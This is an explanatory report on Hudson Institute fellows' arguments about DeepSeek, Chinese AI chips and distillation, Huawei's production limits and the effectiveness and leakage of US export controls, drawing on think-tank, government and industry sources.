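# Hudson Institute Writers on Chinese AI, DeepSeek and Chip Export Controls

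## The think tank, the chips and the export rules

Hudson Institute is a conservative research organisation in Washington that works mainly on defence and foreign policy. Since early 2025, several of its fellows have written about how capable Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) is, how much it depends on American technology, and whether US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are slowing it. The debate intensified after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model nearly as capable as the best American systems at the time. Hudson publishes this work under the fellows' own names, and the fellows disagree with one another.

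### Hudson and its authors

Herman Kahn, Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen founded the institute in 1961 in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, according to Hudson Institute's *History & Values*. Kahn was a physicist who had made his name with studies of nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research centre funded mostly by the US Air Force. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Hudson Institute*, which covers the years after the organisation moved to that city in 1984, calls it a conservative think tank. Hudson Institute says that it promotes "American leadership for a secure, free, and prosperous future". Its writers on China share that goal and all want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about how to achieve it.

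Seven current and former fellows figure in the debate. According to Hudson's biographies, Nury Turkel, a former senior fellow, is a lawyer who specialises in export controls and sanctions and has chaired the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. Thomas Duesterberg, a senior fellow with a background in trade policy, was an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, and later headed a research group for American manufacturers. Arthur Herman, a historian, has also left Hudson. According to Hudson's *2024 Annual Report*, he argued that year in the magazine *Commentary* that the country with the clearest vision for the technology would win an AI cold war.

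Michael Sobolik, a nonresident senior fellow, was an aide to Senator Ted Cruz and wrote a book on competing with China. Jason Hsu, a senior fellow, sat in Taiwan's parliament from 2016 to 2020 and later led a team at Yale that designed a war game about a blockade of the Taiwan Strait. Miles Yu directs Hudson's China Center, teaches history at the US Naval Academy and advised Secretary of State Mike Pompeo on China during the first Trump administration.

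David Feith has been closest to the policy. Hudson Institute's *David Feith* lists two spells in government after several years at *The Wall Street Journal*. In the first Trump term he was a deputy assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific, and in the second he was briefly senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Camino Gonzalez (2025), in *Trump purges several national security advisers*, relayed American press reports that the president had dismissed Feith and other officials after meeting the activist Laura Loomer. Feith is now a senior fellow at Hudson, and when he tells Congress that export controls have worked, he is partly judging the record of administrations he served. Hudson also says he has consulted for unnamed financial and corporate clients.

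Some of Hudson's money comes from companies with a stake in AI and chip policy. In 2024 it took in $32.9 million, 44% of it from investment returns and 15% from corporations. Qualcomm, which designs chips for phones, and Meta, which trains its own AI models, each gave at least $50,000. Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the American arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines, each gave between $20,000 and $49,999. The donor list also includes Taiwan's representative office in the United States and Japan's foreign ministry, but not Nvidia, the company with the most at stake in chip sales to China.

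Hudson's ties to Palantir go beyond that gift. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, is a Hudson trustee and personal donor. The former congressman Mike Gallagher is a distinguished fellow at Hudson and Palantir's head of defence. In November 2025 Hudson gave its annual award to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as Hudson Institute's *Hudson Insider* (2026) reports. Hudson Institute's *Annual Report 2025* states that several Hudson colleagues had taken posts in the State Department, the National Security Council and the Department of War.

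These donors have conflicting interests. Palantir gains when governments spend more on military AI. Qualcomm sells many of its chips to Chinese phone makers and would suffer from a wider break in trade. Tokyo Electron would lose sales if Japanese and Dutch toolmakers had to follow American limits, as Feith recommends. The 2024 report groups donors by gift size and does not link any of them to a particular article, so the list is a reason for caution but does not show that anyone paid for a conclusion.

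### What an AI chip does and who can make one

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To produce each word, a computer multiplies its input by those numbers and adds up the results, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. This is why chips that Nvidia first designed for video-game graphics suit the job. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

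To be useful, such a chip must do arithmetic quickly and fetch the parameters from memory fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Because a large model does not fit on one chip, the chips must also pass data to each other quickly. American rules have at various times targeted each of these three speeds.

Training and deploying an AI model make different demands on chips. In training, thousands of chips run together for weeks to adjust the model's parameters, and the speed depends on how fast they do arithmetic and exchange data. Deployment means running the finished model for users. The model has to read through its parameters for each new fragment of text it writes, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. A chip can therefore be poor for training but good for deployment. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, is such a chip, which is why it became so contentious.

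Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend family and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures it. A factory's capabilities depend first on its process node, the generation of its technology. Chipmakers label nodes in nanometres (7nm, 5nm). The figure no longer measures any part of the chip, but a smaller one generally means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each operation.

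The node depends on the machines that print the circuits. A lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths draw finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. Only one company makes them, ASML of the Netherlands, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. A Chinese factory can still get fine lines out of the older machines by printing a single layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. But each pass takes time and adds another chance of misalignment, so fewer of the chips on each wafer work. China can therefore make advanced chips without EUV, but it is hard to make them cheaply and in large numbers.

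High-bandwidth memory is a further constraint. It is made of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor, so data moves between them much faster than with ordinary memory. Two South Korean companies and one American one dominate production, and joining the stacks to the processor, a step called advanced packaging, requires its own specialised plants. FDD Action is the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank. Its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) counts the chips, the tools, the memory and the packaging among the "choke points" that America and its allies hold.

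In *AI and the American Dream*, his written testimony to the Senate banking committee, Feith (2026) argued that chipmaking equipment may be the most important item to control. A finished chip gives China compute today, whereas the equipment lets it make chips for years and build an industry around them.

### The rules from 2022 to January 2026

Before 2018, American firms along the whole semiconductor supply chain could sell a range of products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. These sales earned the firms revenue and also helped China develop some competitive capabilities. In 2019 the United States began working with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China.

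The main controls date from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, began requiring a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. BIS generally refused these licences. Separately, the Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods of any kind.

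The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips that had slower links, including the H800, essentially a slowed version of its leading H100. It introduced the H800 in March 2023 and could sell it legally in China for about seven months. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links, so a chip could be restricted for its arithmetic speed alone, and Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China without a licence. Nvidia then produced the H20, which had far less arithmetic power but very fast memory.

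The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule extended licensing to most of the world, sorting countries into tiers and capping the computing power that many of them could import. It also incorporated the existing restrictions on Chinese companies' purchases outside China. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and did not formally replace it. Feith thinks there were some good reasons to drop it, but says that doing so seems to have accidentally let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore buy Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which companies in China still could not buy. It was not until 31 May 2026 that BIS stated that such sales need a licence.

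The administration blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. That same month the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for denying advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries. Later that year the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by a listed organisation, but shelved the measure after Beijing threatened retaliation.

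On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as the company's second-best AI chip. The US government would take 25% in return. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, while the H20 scores about 2,400.

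The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the decision through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which was released on 13 January 2026 and took effect two days later. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for such chips. It now reviews applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. An analysis on JD Supra, a site for law firms' briefings, puts the ceiling at a performance score of 21,000, which AMD's rival MI325X also falls under.

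According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the rule requires exporters to certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and set up checks on customers and remote access. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) adds that the easier treatment covers only exports from the United States, and that BIS still presumes denial when the same chips would reach China from a third country.

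Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau statement, saying that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Feith sees the same events as drift. He grants that the licensing terms are fairly restrictive and that China had received no H200s as of April 2026, but suspects Beijing's reluctance may explain the lack of deliveries as much as Washington's discipline does.

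### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether China is catching up is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. The Hudson writers often seem to be answering a single question.

One question is how far China trails in chips, both in quality (how fast a Huawei chip is compared with an Nvidia one) and in quantity (how many chips China can make). Feith's case rests mostly on this gap because he expects compute to matter more than talent, capital, energy or data.

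Another question is how far China trails in models, the systems that people use. Turkel and Duesterberg start here, with DeepSeek. The gap in models can be much narrower than the gap in chips, since a Chinese laboratory does not have to use Chinese hardware. Feith testified that companies smuggle in Nvidia chips, rent them through the cloud from data centres abroad, or train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips are good.

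The hardest question is whether the controls caused whatever gap exists, because nobody can observe a world in which the United States kept selling. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards their goals and have clearly accelerated Beijing's push for self-reliance. FDD Action replies that Xi Jinping's drive for technological independence predates nearly all of the controls, and that the controls mainly force China to use weaker substitutes and raise its costs. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American embargo to provoke it.

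These claims are less opposed than they sound. The controls can speed up a policy that predates them, and China can try harder while still making worse chips than it could have bought. The disagreement is over whether, in the long run, the controls delay China more by denying it foreign chips and machines than they help it by forcing it to build its own industry. Hsu disagrees with Feith and Sobolik on this. He argues that blocking particular chips no longer decides the outcome, while they want the controls tightened.

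## DeepSeek in early 2025: borrowed technology or leaky controls?

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund and runs DeepSeek. By mid-2022, before the main export controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on sale. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. R1, which builds on V3 and reasons through a problem before answering, followed on 20 January 2025. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

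Much of the early commentary took this to mean that good AI no longer needed many expensive chips. At Hudson, Turkel blamed gaps in the export controls for China's progress, while Duesterberg argued that DeepSeek had relied on American data and expertise. Both explanations could be right, but they call for different remedies. Stricter policing of chip sales would not stop researchers from using expertise they gained in earlier jobs, or stop anyone from copying a chatbot's answers.

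### What the $5.6 million covers

The famous $5.576 million figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took less than two months and cost $5.328 million. Teaching V3 to handle longer documents cost $238,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, cost $10,000.

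DeepSeek kept costs low with engineering that suited its hardware. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, because it sends each fragment to a few specialised sub-networks called experts. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual sixteen-bit ones. The experts sit on different chips, which must exchange a lot of data, and the H800's links are slow. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by having the chips send one batch of data while computing another.

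The $5.576 million is therefore what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the work of turning V3 into R1. CSIS cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had together spent $1.63 billion on servers. The two figures are compatible because the larger one covers all the servers the two companies shared, not their use for a single run. Nobody starting from nothing could have built V3 for $5.6 million, and it made no sense to compare that sum with an American laboratory's entire budget.

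### Turkel's demands

Turkel's *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, from around March 2025, starts from the claim that loopholes in US export law enabled China's rapid advances. He says Chinese buyers go through intermediaries and shell companies, some exporters misclassify or under-report what they ship, and allied governments enforce American rules unevenly.

Turkel would first widen the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington require a licence for goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The rule would cover every AI chip, semiconductor and critical technology developed with American tools or software, wherever the factory is. He also wants much larger fines, cash rewards for whistleblowers, and software that searches export and payment records for suspicious patterns. American firms that help customers evade the rules would face criminal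 liability and permanent trade bans.

But the rest of Turkel's argument is about the risks of export controls. He worries that the October 2022 controls restrict whole categories of chips and so threaten the foreign revenue that pays for research at Nvidia, AMD and Intel. His main target is the Diffusion Rule, which was still on the books when he wrote. It put only 18 countries in its least restricted tier and limited sales to well over 100 others, including NATO allies. Turkel argues that buyers who could not get enough American chips might settle for Huawei's weaker ones and come to depend on Chinese technology, while American firms lost sales and had less to spend on research. He adds that Washington had already underestimated Huawei once, over the 7nm chips in its phones.

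These demands can be compatible. Washington could claim authority over nearly every AI chip in the world and still freely license sales to friendly countries, refusing only China and those who resell to it. Turkel seems to mean something like this when he calls for "targeted and unified" controls.

Turkel's approach would be difficult in practice. The Biden administration wrote the Diffusion Rule partly because chips were reaching China through third countries, and Turkel names Hong Kong, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as resale hubs. Without caps on sales, someone has to check what happens to the chips after delivery. Turkel asks for more investigators and for inspections after shipment, but does not estimate how many would be needed. A much wider foreign direct product rule would also bind the allied companies he wants to reassure and give them a reason to buy tools with no American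 technology in them, which is close to his own objection to the Diffusion Rule.

His point about research money was weaker than it looks, at least in early 2025. CSIS notes that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so it sold any chips it couldn't sell in China to other buyers, usually in the United States. Losing foreign sales therefore did not necessarily reduce its revenue while the shortage lasted.

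### How DeepSeek got its chips

Turkel does not trace DeepSeek's chips through the channels he describes. If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, as it says, it did not need those channels, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023.

The gap was in the 2022 rule itself. According to CSIS, the officials who wrote it expected Chinese customers to be stuck with the V100, a 2017 chip, because Nvidia would normally need years to design a new one for China. They did not know that Nvidia could slow down a finished A100 by blowing tiny electrical fuses on it. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not change the rule until October 2023. Revising the limits sooner would have stopped these sales, but whistleblowers and heavier fines would not have, because the sales were legal.

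The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. The researchers could not independently confirm that the company used 2,048 H800s, but calculated that its methods would produce the reported efficiency on that hardware. They also stressed that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it, and suggested looking at clues such as electricity use instead. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek complied. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, offers a better argument that it used only H800s. In his view, many of DeepSeek's techniques compensate for slow links between chips, and a company with plenty of unrestricted H100s would have had less need of them.

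The evidence is less clear for R1 and for DeepSeek's wider stock of chips. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had at least 10,000 H100s. Smuggling on that scale was possible by then. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while the H800 was still legal, but its industry sources described big H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines in case of an inspection. Turkel's proposals are much better suited to this smuggling than to the legal H800 sales.

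### Duesterberg's "shoddy foundation"

Duesterberg was less impressed by the model. In an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *Is Chinese AI All It's Cracked up to Be?*, he asked whether DeepSeek represented revived Chinese innovation or "a Beijing-coordinated deepfake". He concluded that the Chinese challenge appeared to have a "shoddy foundation", which good American policy could undermine. On the television channel NTD, Arthur Herman discussed the need for the United States to remain competitive, according to Hudson Institute.

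A Hudson Institute newsletter sets out the evidence behind Duesterberg's article. The *New York Post* had reported that Microsoft's research labs in China helped train four key DeepSeek researchers, three of whom spent five to ten years there. OpenAI had alleged that DeepSeek used its models to train its own. The Commerce Department was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Duesterberg also wrote that Beijing was propping up share prices to attract foreign investors by encouraging companies to buy back their own shares, having banks lend for the buybacks, and putting $69 billion into the largest banks.

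The financial evidence has little bearing on DeepSeek. Government support can inflate the price of Chinese technology shares, but it cannot make a model solve mathematics problems. DeepSeek was also not waiting for outside investors, because High-Flyer funded it. Liang said in July 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were a problem but money never had been. The evidence also contradicts the suggestion of a deepfake. CSIS reports that researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, and that American companies were adapting DeepSeek's methods.

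His point about Microsoft deserves more attention because it concerns who did the work. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the people who signed DeepSeek's first five research papers. Of the 201 researchers whose careers they could follow, 111 had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent only a year in the United States. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train world-class AI researchers largely by itself, which neither export controls nor spending on compute can address.

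The study's data come from OpenAlex, an automatic catalogue of research papers. It lists DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a drug company, which suggests that it has mixed up some people with namesakes. Such errors probably exaggerate the researchers' foreign ties. But if the catalogue sorts institutions by location, it may also count years at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing as purely Chinese experience, which bears directly on Duesterberg's claim. The *Post*'s account of its four researchers and the study's findings about the other 200 or so could therefore both be right. An American company may have trained some of DeepSeek's most important people, but most of the staff did not depend on American institutions for their education.

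### How much DeepSeek copied

OpenAI's allegation of distillation has held up better than the rest of Duesterberg's evidence. In January 2025 the company said only that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. CSIS thought the evidence quite strong, because early versions of DeepSeek's models often identified themselves as ChatGPT when users asked what they were. That is suggestive but not conclusive, since a model can also pick up this answer from the many ChatGPT responses posted on the web. The University of Virginia researchers also thought distillation likely, mainly because it is so much cheaper than paying people to write and rate thousands of answers. They thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had stolen the parameters of an American model.

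In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, through accounts that it traced to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is what a developer needs to train a reasoning model. Others asked it to grade answers or to write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so it is not neutral, but its account was more specific than OpenAI's. It also attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, two other Chinese laboratories. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign, so its account does not show that Claude's answers were used to train R1.

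The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) states that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained this way. They describe distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy.

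The release dates cast doubt on the claim about R1, because most of the dozen American models that the agencies say DeepSeek used came out after it. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. DeepSeek could have used these for the updated versions of V3 and R1 that it released later in 2025, but not for the original models that shook the stock market. The allegation may still be correct, because the list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which came out early enough. The agencies do not say how much those two contributed to the original models' ability.

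China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use themselves, which defends the method more than it denies that anyone used it.

DeepSeek very probably did train on American models' answers, and Duesterberg was right to take the allegation seriously. But that does not mean the whole foundation was shoddy. Distillation supplies training data, but it does not explain how DeepSeek trained a model of V3's size so cheaply on chips with slow links, and American companies chose to copy those training methods. Other Chinese laboratories may rely more heavily on distillation. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese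 AI model development* (2026) says Z.AI's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

Distillation also complicates Turkel's case. It gives a laboratory some of the benefit of an American company's compute without any chips crossing a border, so even perfect enforcement of the chip rules would not stop it. Anthropic accepts that distillation undermines the controls but argues that the controls still matter, because extracting and using a model's answers at scale also requires advanced chips.

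### From Nvidia to Huawei

The best evidence for Turkel's view of DeepSeek came a year after he wrote. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export controls bar from shipment to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) adds that the official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. If the official was right, the controls were leaking badly by then.

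When DeepSeek released a preview of that model, V4, on 24 April 2026, the publicity was about a different supplier, Huawei. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Huawei promised "full support" for V4 on its Ascend chips. DeepSeek's technical report said the company had verified its method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026).

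That shows V4 can run on Huawei's chips, which is much easier than training it on them. Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of Flash, the smaller version of V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* noted that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Even running the model strained the supply of hardware. DeepSeek warned that capacity would be limited until the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

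In June a Huawei-led team post-trained the full 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government's account in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was real progress, but post-training is usually a small part of training; for V3 it took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours. Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole, according to Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

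Since then DeepSeek has tied itself more closely to Huawei. On 30 September it published Ascend versions of the low-level software its models need to run quickly. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei proves its chips at a leading laboratory and DeepSeek gets compute it cannot buy elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. In December DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

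This resembles Turkel's fear that buyers in friendly countries would turn to Huawei because Washington had rationed American chips. But DeepSeek is the kind of customer he wanted Washington to refuse, and such a customer would be expected to turn to Huawei.

DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the Ascend 950 as the main hardware. If DeepSeek can train V5 this way, smuggled Nvidia chips could no longer explain its success, though the company could still be training on the answers of American models.

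## The case that chip controls are holding China back

How far DeepSeek can go with Ascend chips depends on how many good ones Huawei can make. David Feith told the Senate banking committee on 11 June 2026 that Huawei was making far too few. He argued that compute will probably decide the AI race, that China has less and worse compute than the United States and its allies, and that export controls are a large part of the reason. He also warned that gaps in the rules and weak enforcement put the allied lead at risk. Most of his figures support the claim about China's shortage, and he gave much less evidence that compute decides the race.

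### Where Feith's figures come from

Feith said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He cited Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. McGuire compared the chips on the two companies' public roadmaps by the performance score that BIS uses. He put the gap at about five times and expected it to reach 17 in the second half of 2027. Feith's upper figure probably reflects the Ascend 950, which Huawei released after McGuire wrote and which scores lower than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many operations per second as the 950.

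The 17-fold figure is less certain because it depends on Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not yet released. Epoch AI projects a similar gap for 2027, but mentions reports that the denser racks for Rubin Ultra have been delayed to 2028.

Feith's production figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) converts each country's output of different chips into an equivalent number of B300s. For 2026, IFP expected 6.89 million from the United States and between 62,000 and 160,000 from Huawei. Huawei's output would be 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total, which IFP rounded to 1%-2% and Feith repeated. The American total counts chips designed by American companies, usually made by TSMC.

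Both figures in that ratio were forecasts from October 2025. To get the American figure, IFP estimated that the world would have 3.34 million B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips by the end of 2025 and assumed that this stock would grow to 2.3 times its size in 2026, adding 4.34 million. It then divided that number by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging, to include chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. The low Huawei figure came from SemiAnalysis and the high one from Bloomberg.

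Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate for Huawei is higher. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or 3.8% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects Nvidia to make. At IFP's rate of about 3.8 H100s to one B300, Huawei's output would be roughly 230,000 B300-equivalents, nearly 50% above the top of Feith's range. Feith therefore understated Huawei's output, but a share below 4% supports his argument almost as well as 2% does.

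### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Turkel writes that the Commerce Department had asserted Huawei would not be able to produce 7nm chips at scale for its Mate 60 phones, but the company then sold at least 30 million of the phones. SMIC has since improved its process. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found "incremental but meaningful" progress in the processor of a newer Huawei phone.

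AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because they are much bigger. Defects occur all over a wafer, so the share of working dies (single pieces of silicon) falls exponentially as each die gets larger. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. If 40% of 400-square-millimetre dies worked, the same production line would get about 80% of 100-square-millimetre dies (roughly the size of a phone processor) to work, but only 22% of the 910C's. IFP cites estimates that between 5% and 20% of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. Huawei shrank the 950's dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably so that more of them would work.

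For a while Huawei avoided the problem by ordering dies from TSMC through shell companies that hid its identity. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, in violation of the export controls. As of October 2025, according to IFP, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. This was a serious failure of enforcement. Huawei's use of TSMC also suggests that Feith is right about SMIC, since Huawei would have had less reason to take the risk if SMIC could have supplied enough dies.

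By late 2025 the main constraint had moved from SMIC's manufacturing capacity to high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Less than a tenth of that capacity would yield over a million Ascend dies, even with many rejects. Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between Washington's announcement of memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. The stockpile was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 more in 2026.

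Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. This estimate is the closest thing to a direct measure of what the controls have prevented. But Huawei has partly worked around the controls by using slower, more plentiful memory. Half of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make this year are 950PRs, which use this memory and are better suited to reading a prompt than to writing the answer. Patel and colleagues had judged such memory unsuitable for leading models. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and most of the rest rely on the slower kind or on what remains of the stockpile.

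Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* cites a Bloomberg report that some American officials thought Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, and that this helped persuade the White House to allow H200 sales. Epoch AI's estimate is far lower, at 430,000.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be its first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does, and TSMC is still improving. Even if China expanded memory production 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of only 12 to 18 million H100s that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

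The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours chip sales to China, objects to comparing single chips. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* points out that Huawei competes by linking many chips into one system. Huawei's Atlas 950 links 8,192 chips and has 6.7 times the processing power of the Nvidia system ITIF compares it with. Epoch AI agrees that this is where Huawei is most competitive, though Huawei has not published the data needed to judge how well the chips work together. But Huawei has a limited supply of chips, so the more it puts in each system, the fewer systems it can build. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

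### Do the controls bite or leak?

Feith told the senators that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. He presented this as a failure of enforcement, but elsewhere in the testimony he listed China's smuggling efforts among the signs of "a policy that is biting". Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more and better chips than they can get legally, but more smuggling would not mean that the controls work better. To judge how well they work, one has to compare the smuggled chips with what China would have bought without controls.

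The estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which used two methods. Epoch AI first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of these come from the cases of Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected smuggling by assuming that investigators find between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. Combining them gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

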